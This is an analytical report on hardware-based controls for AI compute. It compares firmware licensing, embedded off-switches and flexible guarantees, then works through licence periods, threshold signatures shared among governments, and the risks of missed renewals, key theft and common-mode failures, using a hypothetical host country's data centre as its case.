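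A chip without a licence could also slow down instead of stopping. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a scheme from the research institute RAND in which GPUs drop to 1% of their performance. Intel already sells processors with some functions locked until the customer buys a licence. At 1%, H's site would do the work of 1,000 chips and need almost eight years to perform 10^26 operations. It could still save its files and keep a small service running for hospitals, so slowing the chips would be a gentler first step than stopping them.

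### Licensing in existing firmware

Petrie's 2024 design is the quickest to deploy because a manufacturer could release it as a firmware update. The chip needs a start-up check that rejects firmware without the manufacturer's signature, protection against reinstalling older versions, and memory that is hard to alter and keeps its contents without power. Nvidia's documentation suggests the H100 has all three.

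Each licence in this scheme carries the chip's identity number and a serial number, and the chip accepts only licences with a higher serial number than the last one it used. The regulator can therefore issue licences in advance, but the owner could stockpile them for use after a cutoff. Petrie suggests that before issuing more licences, regulators demand signed evidence from the chip that it has used its earlier ones.

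The chip's memory may limit how often the regulator can renew licences. Petrie proposes recording used licences in fuses that the chip can blow only once, and guesses that an existing chip might have tens or hundreds to spare. If each licence took one fuse, a chip with 100 spare fuses would run out in less than two years with weekly licences, but would last more than eight years with monthly ones. A chip that sent a fresh random number with each request for permission would avoid this limit.

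In 2024 Petrie estimated that engineers could build a proof of concept in three months and a more robust version in six, and that the firmware update could reach new and previously sold chips within a year. Those estimates assume that the manufacturer cooperates. Only Nvidia can sign firmware for its chips, and it publicly opposes kill switches. A government could try to compel Nvidia to sign the update, and could press chip owners to install it by making installation a condition of warranties or future export approvals. Hendrycks and colleagues also propose periodic authorisation through firmware, but in their proposal the compute provider would grant it, which would not by itself give several governments control.

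H's 100,000 chips could receive the update if the site's operator cooperated. The parties would have to install it, block older versions and verify both steps while relations were still good. The update would give S some protection within a year, but it would rely on security features that Nvidia did not design to withstand attacks by a government with the chips in its own laboratory.

### Thousands of switches in one chip

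Petrie's 2025 design spreads thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, across the chip, and each goes through the licence cycle separately. Each block also performs a minor but necessary task, such as part of an addition or directing data left or right. When a block's allowance runs out, it stops doing that task and the chip's calculations go wrong. To unlock the chip, an attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the ordinary circuits around them.

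The circuit that checks signatures needs about 9,000 logic gates, or roughly 36,000 transistors, and Petrie estimates that a whole block needs under 40,000. Ten thousand blocks would need at most 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. Ansari thinks 40,000 transistors per block looks tight once designers add protection against electronic snooping and interference. But even blocks three times as large would need only 1.5% of the H100's transistors, so size is unlikely to rule out the design.

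The number of licences could be a bigger burden. With 10,000 blocks on each chip, H's site would have a billion blocks, each with its own nonce. If the keyholders signed each licence separately, every government whose signature was required would have to sign about 1,650 licences a second to renew them weekly, or 11,600 to renew them daily. Computers can do this, but officials could not review each request. They would have to approve an allocation for the whole site and let machines sign licences within it.

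A manufacturer has to include the blocks when it designs the chip, so this approach would not cover the accelerators already in H. The public keys are also part of the circuit, which Petrie prefers because nobody can then change them, by mistake or on purpose. But the governments would have to agree on the keys before production began, and a dispute over who should hold them could delay the chips or leave them without a switch.

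### A processor that checks the rules

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, the designs behind the mutual veto described earlier, can do more than turn a chip on and off. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes their two main parts: a guarantee processor that monitors the accelerator and checks its work against agreed rules, and a secure enclosure that protects the processor and accelerator from physical interference.

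In the most robust version, the processor sits between the accelerator and the network, so all data must pass through it. It could count the operations in a training run that used many chips and stop the run at an agreed limit. The simpler licences can't distinguish a hospital's chatbot from a forbidden training run. Being able to tell them apart would be valuable in Plan A, whose parties want existing models to keep working while new training stops. H's bargain doesn't need this, because S would want the whole site to stop after a seizure.

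The parties could also update the rules if enough of the approvers named in advance agreed. They could therefore change the treaty's definition of a forbidden training run without replacing the chips.

If the parties only want to verify past use, the enclosure has to show that somebody has opened it. To enforce limits on future use, it must also permanently disable the chip before an intruder can bypass those limits, which for the owner amounts to destroying the chip. An agreement that allows governments to disable chips only temporarily would therefore need an explicit exception for tampering, and would have to say who pays when a technician's mistake triggers the enclosure.

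Petrie and Aarne think that integrating the processor into the accelerator would give the best security. They estimate that adding it to all the leading designs would take one to four years, and that the new chips would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to displace older ones in frontier AI development, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years.

Manufacturers could act sooner by retrofitting existing machines, such as by replacing the network card with one that contains a guarantee processor. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) estimates that engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then add it to existing chips. H's site could use such a retrofit, but fitting enclosures in 1,400 liquid-cooled racks would be a large job, and the sealed hardware would be harder to repair.

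Petrie and Aarne roughly guess that the extra cost would become a significant burden at 1% to 2% in ordinary circumstances, 5% if regulations required the equipment, and 20% if political leaders strongly supported it. On H's $5.3 billion site, 2% would be about $106 million and 20% just over $1 billion.

### How soon the designs could be ready

Ansari's survey, published in April 2026, rates 20 ways of governing AI hardware by their readiness. It finds that governments could deploy physical inspections now. It places off-switches inside chips and flexible guarantees under research and development, a category for ideas that are technically plausible but have no working prototype. Control of training runs by several parties ranks lowest, as speculative. Ansari considers remote disabling a research problem on technical grounds but speculative on political grounds, because many countries would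 refuse to let chip-producing states hold such power over them.

The survey relies on published work and takes the more cautious view when sources disagree, so a chip maker could privately be further along. Its ratings don't conflict with Petrie's estimate that firmware licensing could be ready within a year, because the two concern different adversaries. Ansari rates licensing based on today's commercial security features as near-term, but says that a version able to resist a state with physical access, such as a host that has seized a data centre, needs more research.

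Ansari cites an estimate that new hardware would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. If a leading manufacturer started in January 2027, it would have a chip between mid-2028 and the end of 2030, and that chip would become widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

In Plan A, the United States and China make their deal in 2029, when most of their existing chips would lack kill switches. The plan could still work, because its threat applies to compute built during the slowdown. If compute grew 100-fold by 2033, as Forethought estimates, about 99% of it would be new. The kill switch design would have to be ready when that expansion began in 2030, and on the slower estimate it would be a year late.

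| Design | What it needs | When it could be ready | Can it work on installed chips? | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware licensing | An update signed by the manufacturer; suitable security features in the chip | Within about a year | Yes, if the site's operator cooperates | The whole chip |
| Embedded off-switches | A new chip design; public keys chosen before production | After 18 months to 4 years of development; widespread about 4 years later | No | The whole chip |
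| Flexible guarantees | A guarantee processor and a secure enclosure | Retrofit designed and tested in under 2 years; integrated version dominant after 3.7 to 7.9 years | Yes, by retrofit | The whole chip or selected uses |

If H wants an arrangement for its present chips, it should ask for firmware licensing. It should also put a clause about hardware switches in the contract for their replacements, since accelerators become obsolete within a few years and the company would have to refit the site anyway.

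### Cruder means for the meantime

Until a chip-level switch is available, governments would have to rely on inspectors, circuit breakers and cables. Scher and Thiergart note that foreign officials could begin inspections immediately, counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure none leave. They argue that giving inspectors wider access like this can often substitute for technology that does not yet exist.

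If H and S agreed to stop the site, H's grid company could cut the power while neutral inspectors watched technicians disconnect the generators and batteries. The inspectors could seal the switches and leave a meter on the supply line. The site draws 140 megawatts before cooling, so any large-scale restart would be obvious. This method leaves the chips intact and is easy to reverse.

But cutting the power depends on the host. H could break the seals and turn the power back on, and the inspectors could tell S about the breach but not prevent it. Cutting the power would therefore give S very little protection against H. It is more useful in bargains where the host helps with enforcement, as Mongolia and Canada might under Plan A.

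Inspectors could also prevent large training runs without shutting down other services. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and very slow links between groups. The slow links could carry text to and from users but not the much larger volumes of data that chips exchange during training. H's site would become about 780 groups. Scher and Thiergart think this would require only minor changes to existing technology, and the inspectors would not have to see anyone's code.

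This method may become less effective because developers are learning to train models with less communication between chips. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections, and that one project synchronised its machines only every 38 minutes. Those models are far smaller than a trillion-parameter model, but an agreement meant to last ten years should not rely on slow cables alone.

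### Choosing the licence period

If the chips in H do need licences, and H seizes the site immediately after a renewal, the most computing H can do with them is 4 × 10^19 useful operations a second multiplied by the licence period in seconds.

| Licence period | Operations possible after seizure | Value of the work | Renewals a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 3.5 × 10^24 | $2.9 million | 365 |
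| 7 days | 2.4 × 10^25 | $20 million | 52 |
| 30 days | 1.0 × 10^26 | $86 million | 12 |
| 90 days | 3.1 × 10^26 | $259 million | 4 |

The values come from the earlier illustration, in which the site's work is worth $1.05 billion in the first year.

A US executive order of October 2023 required developers to report any AI system trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*. Ansari notes that a later order revoked it in January 2025. H's site could perform 10^26 operations in 29 days, so a 30-day licence would allow a training run just large enough to have fallen under that rule. A seven-day licence would allow about a quarter of that much computation. Training Grok 4 would take the site about 145 days, longer than even a 90-day licence would allow.

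H itself probably could not use the time so well. It would need months to get its own software running on the servers, and even a 30-day licence would expire before then. Even if the software were ready on the first day, H's inexperienced staff might have to split the site among ten jobs, each performing at most about 1 × 10^25 operations in a month. The longer licence would be much more dangerous if it were held by a rival with its own experts and software prepared in advance, or if the company's engineers agreed to stay.

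Ansari cites an estimate that fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model, typically takes less than 1% of the computing used for the original training. If the original training took 10^26 operations, the site could perform 1% of that in about seven hours. If H's officials had copied the company's model weights and could run their own code, even a one-day licence would give them time to adapt the model. Licences therefore can't replace measures to protect the weights.

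The operator will also want to renew licences early to avoid interruptions, which increases the amount of computing a seizure could yield. If it renewed weekly licences two days before they expired, each chip could hold up to nine days of use, or 3.1 × 10^25 operations across the site. The parties should negotiate over this maximum rather than the nominal licence period.

Shorter licences make the site more vulnerable to ordinary failures. Petrie recommends periods measured in days, so that the operator has time to restore communications or deliver licences by another route. If licences lasted an hour, a damaged cable could stop the site, losing about $120,000 of work an hour. A keyholder whose signature was essential could also demand a concession at each renewal, and daily licences would give it 365 opportunities a year, compared with 12 under monthly licences.

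The right licence period also depends on the bargain. Under Plan A, according to the earlier estimates, there would be two to six weeks to stop a race to superintelligence in 2033, and 14 hours to four and a half days in 2040. A 30-day licence could therefore be too long by 2033, and a seven-day licence would be too long by 2040. The keyholders could shorten the period without changing the chips, because they set the permitted amount in each signed message. They could start with monthly licences and agree on a schedule for shortening them as compute accumulated.

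For the site in H, weekly licences with a two-day buffer would be a reasonable start. If H then seized the site, it would get at most nine days of work, worth about $26 million, from machines that might otherwise bring in $2.6 billion over five years. H could still hurt the company by taking the site, but it would gain almost nothing from the chips unless it and its allies held enough keys to renew the licences themselves.

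### What exists now

Governments and companies have made more progress on locating chips than on disabling them. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that foreign neoclouds must use its Fleet Intelligence software. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the software can track processors for US government audits.

A server at a known place can also verify roughly where a chip is by timing the chip's reply to a signed message. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within ten milliseconds can be no more than 1,500 kilometres away. Several servers can narrow the area. Ansari cites an estimate that a worldwide network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

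Such a check can expose smuggling, but it would not detect a seizure in H, because the chips would still be in their approved location. Even if the chips were designed to stop working outside H, whoever seized them could still use them inside H.

The US Chip Security Act would make some form of tracking compulsory. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips sent abroad. The mechanism must help verify whether someone has illegally diverted the chips, and could be software, firmware, hardware or physical measures such as periodic audits. Rehman, who has no legal background, objects that smugglers could prepare for inspections unless they came at random or at very short notice.

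The bill has since moved close to becoming law. Faisal reports that Senator Tim Scott, whose approval was the last one needed, agreed on 3 December to attach it and two other export-control bills to the annual defence bill. A senior House Republican released the defence bill's text on 8 December, and *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reported that the House could vote that week. On 9 December, *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (The Business Times, 2026) reported that the House's final version included the Chip Security Act and that Congress was on track to pass the package within days.

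An exporter could meet the requirement in the March version through audits alone. If the Commerce Department chose signed location checks instead, manufacturers would have to give each chip a protected secret key and record which key each chip had. A later licensing scheme could use the keys and the records to identify the chips it covered, but governments would still have to add the allowance, the countdown and the halt.

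## Dividing the keys among several governments

If S alone signed the licences for the chips in H, it could shut the site down over any quarrel by withholding its signature for nine days. H would then depend entirely on the government whose promise it was trying to secure. Other countries that buy AI chips would also worry about any single keyholder, and some might refuse chips with the switch. An n-out-of-m rule would reduce this worry, but the governments would have to decide how many signatures to require and whose.

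### Why buyers would resist a single keyholder

The United States is the most likely single keyholder because American companies design most AI chips. In *This Chip will Self-Destruct*, Kellerman objects that the ability to track and remotely disable those chips would give one country enormous power over everyone else. Kellerman compares this to European fears about the F-35, an American fighter jet that many allies fly. The jet needs maintenance, software updates and intelligence data that pass through the United States, and Washington could withhold them, although rumours of a hidden kill switch were false.

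Kellerman draws on the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, who call this kind of power "weaponized interdependence". A state that controls a hub in an economic network can coerce others that cannot bypass it. For AI chips the hub is design, where Kellerman puts Nvidia's market share at 70% to 95%. In August 2020 the US government used a similar position against the Chinese company Huawei by threatening to cut off chip suppliers in Taiwan and South Korea from American software and equipment.

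This power may not last. China is developing alternatives to Nvidia's chips, and Kellerman expects American leverage to fade if it succeeds. The EU wants to make 20% of the world's chips by 2030, although estimates suggest it will make only 11.7%. A switch that only Washington could use would give both another reason to hurry. Ansari warns that governments can control AI through hardware only while chip production stays concentrated, and that this period is getting shorter.

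The switch is useful only if the chips contain it, which depends on other countries. That gives Washington a reason to share the keys, even though it could argue that a single keyholder acts faster and can't be deadlocked. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) cites the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, for the view that countries with access to cutting-edge chips would have to coordinate to make sure all of them had the mechanism. The United States could offer a share of the keys in return.

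### Two ways to sign together

In the simplest method, each of the m governments holds its own secret key, and the chip stores all m public keys. Every government that agrees to a renewal signs the same licence. The chip accepts the licence once it has verified signatures from n different keys. The site can collect the signatures one by one, so the governments don't have to be online at the same time.

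Alternatively, the keyholders can jointly produce one signature, so the chip stores only one public key. Each government holds a share of the matching secret key, which nobody holds in full, and any n governments can sign together.

Suppose the secret is 7 and any three of five keyholders must be able to recover it. The keyholders hide it in a random curve whose height at zero is 7, such as f(x) = 7 + 2x + x². Their five shares are the curve's heights at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which are 10, 15, 22, 31 and 42. Three points determine a curve of this kind, so the holders of the first three shares could recover the secret as 3 × 10 − 3 × 15 + 22 = 7. Two points are consistent with every possible secret, so two keyholders would learn nothing about it. Real systems use numbers about 77 digits long.

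The keyholders should never recover the secret, because anyone who saw it could sign alone from then on. Some types of signature can be produced without recovering it. To make a Schnorr signature, a signer multiplies the secret key by a number calculated from the message and adds a random number. Each keyholder can do this with its own share, using the weights 3, −3 and 1 from the example, and the results add up to a valid signature under the full key. Petrie's security blocks would check a different type, ECDSA, according to Ansari. Governments could also produce ECDSA signatures jointly, but the calculation is more complicated.

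Separate signatures show which governments approved a licence, and three of them take up only about 200 bytes. *2025 Tweets*, a set of posts about a meeting of the developer group Blockchain Commons, points out that FROST, a method for joint Schnorr signatures, hides from outsiders who signed and even whether there was more than one signer. That secrecy could protect a small country that S had threatened. But after a seizure, S would want to know which governments were keeping the site running, and with a joint signature only the signers would know. Separate signatures therefore seem better for an agreement meant to hold governments to their commitments.

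The parties also need a way to replace a keyholder that loses its key or leaves the agreement. With separate signatures, a firmware update could make the chip reject the old public key and accept a new one. In Petrie's embedded design, the keys are part of the circuit, so a former keyholder's key would remain valid for the life of the chip. With a joint signature, the remaining governments can issue new shares of the same secret without changing the chip. But the old shares would still work with one another, so three governments that secretly kept theirs could continue to sign.

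Replacing a keyholder should take more signatures than renewing a licence. If three of five governments could do both, they could expel the other two and run the system alone. If all five had to agree, they could never remove a government that refused to go. Requiring four of the five signatures is a reasonable compromise.

### Who can stop the chips and who can keep them running

Suppose the chips need a licence signed by n of m keyholders to run. If r keyholders refuse, m − r are left, and the licence fails when m − r is smaller than n. Stopping the chips therefore takes at least m − n + 1 refusals. If the chips instead run until n keyholders sign a shutdown order, any m − n + 1 keyholders can prevent the shutdown by refusing to sign.

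For five keyholders, the smallest groups with each power are:

| Signatures required | Can keep the chips running with a licence | Can stop them by refusing a licence | Can stop them with a shutdown order | Can prevent a shutdown order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 |

Requiring more signatures can thus make a shutdown either easier or harder, depending on whether governments are signing a licence to operate or a shutdown order. If all five governments must sign, any one of them can stop the site by refusing to sign the licence, or keep it running by refusing to sign the shutdown order.

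To block a decision alone, a state needs one more vote than the total minus the number required to pass it. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) leaves out the extra vote. With five votes and three required, its formula gives two, but the other three votes could still pass the decision, so the state would need three.

Stopping the chips takes four governments under either a two-out-of-five licence or a four-out-of-five shutdown order. But if a government is silent, perhaps because its signing office has lost power, its silence counts towards stopping the chips under the licence and towards keeping them running under the shutdown order.

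If the chips accept both licences and shutdown orders, the number of signatures required for each must be chosen together. Suppose five governments hold keys, and three signatures can renew a licence but two can cancel it. Two governments could then cancel every licence that the other three issued. With m keyholders and n signatures needed to renew, requiring m − n + 1 signatures to cancel, or three in this example, avoids the problem. Any two groups of three among the five keyholders have at least one member in common, so some government would have to sign both the licence and its cancellation.

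### Missed renewals and stolen keys

Keyholders will sometimes miss a renewal by accident. If each of them independently misses a round with probability p, the chance that the licence fails is the chance that at least m − n + 1 of them miss it:

P = Σ C(m, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(m − k), for k from m − n + 1 to m

Here C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k keyholders out of m. For example, there are 10 ways to choose three out of five.

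Suppose each of five keyholders misses 2% of renewals. A five-out-of-five licence fails unless all of them sign, so it fails in 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6%, of rounds. With weekly renewals that is about five times a year. A three-out-of-five licence fails only if three or more miss the same round:

10 × 0.02³ × 0.98² + 5 × 0.02⁴ × 0.98 + 0.02⁵ ≈ 0.00008

That is about 0.008% of rounds, or roughly once every 250 years. A four-out-of-five licence fails in 0.38% of rounds, or about once every five years. H's two-day buffer would cover a short delay, so a failed round would not always stop the site.

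The same formula gives the risk from theft. If each of the five keys has a 1% chance of being stolen in a year, the yearly risk that enough keys are stolen to authorize a shutdown is 1 − 0.99⁵, or 4.9%, when the order needs one signature. The risk falls to about 0.1% with two required signatures and about 0.001% with three.

These figures assume that the governments notice thefts or change their keys every year. If they did neither for ten years, each key would have a 9.6% chance of having been stolen by the end, and the chance that thieves had at least three of the five would be about 0.75%. That is about 75 times the ten-year risk with yearly replacement, which is a serious drawback of building the keys permanently into the chip.

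### When keyholders fail together

These low failure rates assume that the keyholders fail independently, which real governments often would not. They may buy the same signing equipment, for example, and a single fault could then stop them all. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. If a shared fault stopped all five governments from signing in 0.1% of rounds, the failure rate of a three-out-of-five licence would rise from 0.008% to about 0.108%, or once in 18 years. Almost all of that risk would come from the shared fault, and adding more keyholders with the same equipment would not reduce it.

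Theft works the same way. If there were a 0.1% chance each year that a single flaw exposed three of the keys, the risk that a thief could forge a three-signature shutdown order would be about a hundred times the earlier figure.

Alliances affect deliberate choices too. Under a three-out-of-five rule, if three keyholders always followed the same government, that government could run or stop the chips on its own. The binomial formula can't estimate this risk because a government that refuses for political reasons isn't failing at random.

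Governments that are not allies can still come under the same pressure. If three of them ran their signing systems on American cloud services, a US order could cut off all three in one evening, as the directive of June 2026 cut off every user of two Anthropic models. A large country could also threaten several small keyholders with tariffs at once. Before they count signatures, the parties should ask who supplies each keyholder's computers, who defends its territory and who buys its exports.

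### Earlier proposals for multi-party signing

*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, August 2024) proposes that an AI chip should accept new firmware only if a set number of authorised parties have signed it. The firmware would contain the rules for using the chip and would expire after about three months. According to a memo from the same month, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)*, the aim is that no major power should be technically able to break agreed rules by itself.

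Aarne and Petrie later compared two ways to approve such rules. If every member has to sign, no faction can pass rules that single out another member's chips. But the group can restrict AI only as far as its most risk-tolerant member will accept, and decisions get slower as the group grows. If a supermajority is enough, the group can overrule a member that refuses to sign, but it can also pass rules that single out that member's chips. Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist on a veto.

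That veto would be dangerous if it also covered renewals, because one government could let the old rules expire and lock everybody's chips. Aarne and Petrie suggest requiring all approvers to sign any change to the rules, but letting a smaller number extend the existing ones. If that number were one, a government could publicly approve stricter rules and secretly extend the old ones for its own data centres. To prevent this, they propose that chips report which version they are running, or that each government keep its key in a device that cannot sign two conflicting versions.

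The best-known proposal comes from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) suggested that industrial AI hardware should run only if it received a signature every week from each of three major international bodies, at least one of them not affiliated with a military. The goal would be to give people time to prepare if AI became dangerous, by cutting the world's available compute by 90% to 99% for a year or two.

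The signatures in Buterin's scheme would not name a particular device, so the three bodies could not license one machine without licensing all of them. That makes it hard to exempt armed forces or to punish a single country. The scheme is also useless for the bargain with H, since S could stop the chips in H only by stopping industrial AI everywhere, including at home. Under the blocking rule, any one of the three bodies could cause that worldwide stop. If each accidentally missed 2% of renewals, the world's industrial AI chips would go without a new licence about three times a year. Buterin calls the idea a stopgap, because a computation that needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in five years.

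### Lessons from internet and missile keys

An n-out-of-m system already protects the internet's domain name system, which translates names into numerical addresses. ICANN, the California non-profit that coordinates it, keeps the secret key that signs the system's top level in tamper-resistant machines at two American sites. Four times a year, staff and volunteers meet at one of the sites for a scripted, publicly broadcast ceremony, which normally produces signatures for the next three months. Each site has seven volunteers who hold the keys to safe-deposit boxes, and staff need the smartcards from at least three boxes to switch on the machine.

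The system has kept working despite several mishaps. In February 2020 a broken lock on a safe delayed a ceremony by four days. That April, when the pandemic prevented travel, some volunteers sent their keys to ICANN's staff, who signed nine months' worth of material at once. This kept the internet working, but it left the keys with the organisation the volunteers were supposed to check. ICANN also postponed replacing the main key by a year, to October 2018, because some network operators were not ready.

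Governments could copy ICANN's public script, outside witnesses and spare signatures. But ICANN's volunteers are there to protect the key against misuse by insiders and gain nothing by refusing to turn up, whereas a government could gain a great deal by withholding its signature. A rival of the United States would also be unlikely to accept the same arrangement for AI chips, because ICANN owns the machines and chooses the volunteers, and both sites are under US jurisdiction.

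Nuclear forces divide authority more strictly. In an American Minuteman missile squadron, five underground control centres each have a crew of two officers, who must turn their keys together. Any two of the five centres can launch the squadron's missiles, so by the blocking rule, stopping a launch takes refusals from four crews. This system guards against a rogue officer and against the loss of some centres in an attack. But all the crews serve under one president, who can order a launch without anyone else's consent, so the system doesn't divide the decision to launch.

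From 1959 to 1963, Britain and the United States shared control of American-made Thor missiles at bases in eastern England. A British officer held the key to launch each missile, and an American officer held the key to arm its warhead. The comparison with AI chips fails because refusing to launch a Thor missile cost nothing on an ordinary day, while refusing an operating licence shuts down a working business. In H's case, a refusal would cost about $2.9 million a day. Britain and the United States were also close allies, whereas an AI agreement may have to bind rivals.

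### Choosing keyholders for country H

H and S will each insist on a key. Other candidates are a supplier state, a rival of S and a treaty body.

A supplier state may already have more power than a key would give it. If the chip checks licences in firmware and only Nvidia can sign that firmware, the US government could order the company to sign a version that ignores the other keyholders. To prevent this, the parties would have to put firmware updates under the same n-out-of-m rule, as Petrie and colleagues propose. If S is the United States, giving another key to the supplier state would give S two votes. H could ask for that key to go instead to another country important to the supply chain, such as the Netherlands, Taiwan or South Korea, although all three depend on the United States for their security.

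A rival of S would be the hardest candidate for S to pressure. But it might sign for a site that H had wrongly seized in order to hurt S, or trade its signature to H for computing time. In Plan A, the rival has to hold a decisive key because each side's fear of the other enforces the deal. H's bargain doesn't require a rival to hold such a key, and S would probably find a rival's key the hardest to accept.

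A treaty body sounds more neutral, but none exists for this purpose. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes a possible International AI Agency, modelled on the UN's nuclear watchdog, that would monitor how countries regulate frontier AI. A separate agreement would deny advanced chips to countries that failed the agency's standards. Belfield thinks such institutions may take years or decades to build. Member governments would also control them, so a treaty body dominated by allies of S would not be an independent keyholder.

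Smaller states could share a key. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a bloc of them act as one approver, which would give them a reason to join. H could share a bloc's key for data centres in other countries and keep its own key for the site on its soil.

### Whether H's and S's own keys should count

The chip can only check signatures, so it can't exclude a government for breaking its promise, even though it seems wrong to let that government vote on the consequences. After a seizure, H and S would each accuse the other of breaking the deal, H because S cut off access and S because H took the site. The parties have to choose a rule beforehand that works whichever of them is at fault.

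H would always sign for a site it had just seized, so a three-out-of-five licence would need only two more signatures from the other four keyholders. S would refuse, so H would need both signatures from the remaining three governments, here called the outsiders, and S would need two of them to refuse to block the licence. The votes of H and S cancel out, and the result is the same as if neither had a key.

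Other thresholds favour one side. If a licence required four of the five signatures, H would need all three outsiders to sign, so S could stop the site if just one of them refused. If it required two, H would need only one outsider to sign. Aarne and Petrie mention a licence that is valid with the signature of any one of several major states, so that a shutdown requires all of them to agree. If H were one of those states, it could license the seized site by itself, and the switch would give S no protection.

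The parties could also accept a licence if H and S both sign it or if two of the three outsiders do. In ordinary weeks, H and S would renew it by themselves. In a dispute, the outsiders would decide, as they would under a three-out-of-five rule. If each signer again has a 2% chance of missing a renewal, this licence would fail in about 0.005% of rounds. The outsiders would have to practise regularly, or they might discover during a crisis that their equipment no longer worked.

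This rule would fit the step-in clause proposed earlier. The outsiders could promise in advance to renew the licence during a takeover the clause allows and to refuse renewal after any other takeover. This would give S some protection against an unlawful seizure and assure H that S could not use the switch to defeat a lawful one.

### Majorities within blocs

When two blocs of countries distrust each other, requiring a set number of signatures may not protect either of them. Suppose six governments hold keys, three in each bloc, and a licence to run chips needs any four signatures. One bloc could run its chips by winning over a single member of the other, even if the other two members objected. A nested rule would require signatures from two of the three governments in each bloc. The total would still be four, but neither bloc could proceed without a majority of the other.

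Under the nested rule, each bloc keeps its veto even if one member loses its key or defects. The rule also makes accidental failure more likely, because two missed signatures in the same bloc are enough to stop the chips. If each government missed 2% of renewals, a simple four-out-of-six licence would fail in about 0.015% of rounds and the nested one in about 0.24%. With weekly renewals, the simple licence would fail about once in 126 years and the nested one about once in eight years. Plan A's parties might accept the higher risk, since each wants to be sure it can stop the other.

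The table below compares the rules for a case in which H is in one bloc and S is in the other. The second column assumes that H has seized the site and signs, while S refuses.

| Rule | Whose signatures H still needs | Smallest group that can stop the chips | Rounds that fail by accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any 3 of 5 | Two of the three outsiders | Any three keyholders | 0.008% |
| Any 4 of 5 | All three outsiders | Any two keyholders | 0.38% |
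| H and S, or 2 of 3 outsiders | Two of the three outsiders | Two outsiders with either H or S | 0.005% |
| Any 4 of 6 | Three of the four outsiders | Any three keyholders | 0.015% |
| 2 of 3 in each bloc | One partner of H and both partners of S | Any two keyholders in one bloc | 0.24% |

For H's site, the rule that lets H and S renew together and leaves disputes to three outside governments looks best. Choosing those governments would be the hard part of the negotiation, because H would want ones that S couldn't pressure and S would want its allies. In investment arbitration, which faces a similar problem, each side often names one arbitrator and they agree on the third. If H and S did the same, the two governments they named would probably support whoever had chosen them, so the third would decide whether the chips kept running. Both sides would then concentrate their threats and favours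 on that government, so H should look for one that is rich enough to resist them and sells little to either side.

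## Checking for accidental shutdowns, stolen keys and tampering

Before H, S and the three outside governments accept the switch, an independent assessor should look for ways it could stop chips that should be running, or fail to stop chips after a seizure. Nobody has operated such a system, so the assessor would have to rely on design papers and on evidence from accidents and thefts in older systems that depend on signatures and updates.

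### Renewals that fail to arrive

A keyholder can miss a renewal because its signing office loses power, a cable breaks or an official makes a mistake. The site normally renews its weekly licences two days early, so the first sign of a missed renewal would be chips with less than two days left on their licences. If nobody acted on the warning, the site would stop and lose about $2.9 million of work a day.

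Having several keyholders makes accidental shutdowns rare, as long as the keyholders fail independently. But a fault and a refusal look the same from the site, because either way the licence doesn't arrive. Ansari lists how to handle an unresponsive signatory among the open questions about multiparty control. The agreement could require a government that refuses a licence to send a signed refusal, and treat silence as a fault. If a government was silent, a neutral custodian could release a spare three-day licence, since firmware licensing allows governments to sign licences in advance. After a seizure, however, an outside government that didn't want to take sides could keep the site running by saying nothing, which would give H another $8.6 million of work.

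Licences can also expire because everyone forgets to renew them. On 6 December 2018, a certificate expired in network software made by the Swedish company Ericsson, and about 32 million users of O2's British mobile network lost their data service for most of the day. Spare machines running the same software with the same expiry date did not help.

The site can reduce this risk by staggering its chips' expiry dates so that a seventh of them renew each day. If renewals stopped, the first chips would halt after two days and the last after nine, giving engineers a week to find the fault before the whole site went down. Staggering would also strengthen the threat against H. Whenever H acted, the chips would have an average of five and a half days left, so H would get about $16 million of work instead of the $26 million it could get by acting just after all the chips had renewed together.

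Clocks are another weak point. A licence that ends on a calendar date requires the chip to keep track of the date, and a clock that jumped forward could end thousands of licences early. Petrie's firmware design avoids this by counting the chip's cycles, but the licence runs out sooner if the chip runs faster. The sample licence of 10^15 cycles lasts 6.8 days at 1.7 billion cycles a second and 5.9 days if the operator runs the chip 15% faster. A routine performance update could use up nearly half of the two-day buffer. The assessor should check that the site raises an alarm based on the allowance left in the chips, not the date of the last renewal.

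### A faulty update that reaches every chip

In a common-mode failure, one cause disables all the parts that were supposed to back each other up. The CrowdStrike outage of 19 July 2024 is a well-documented case. The company sent a faulty configuration file to computers running its security software. The file made the software look for a twenty-first value in a list of twenty, which crashed the computers. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but 8.5 million machines had already crashed.

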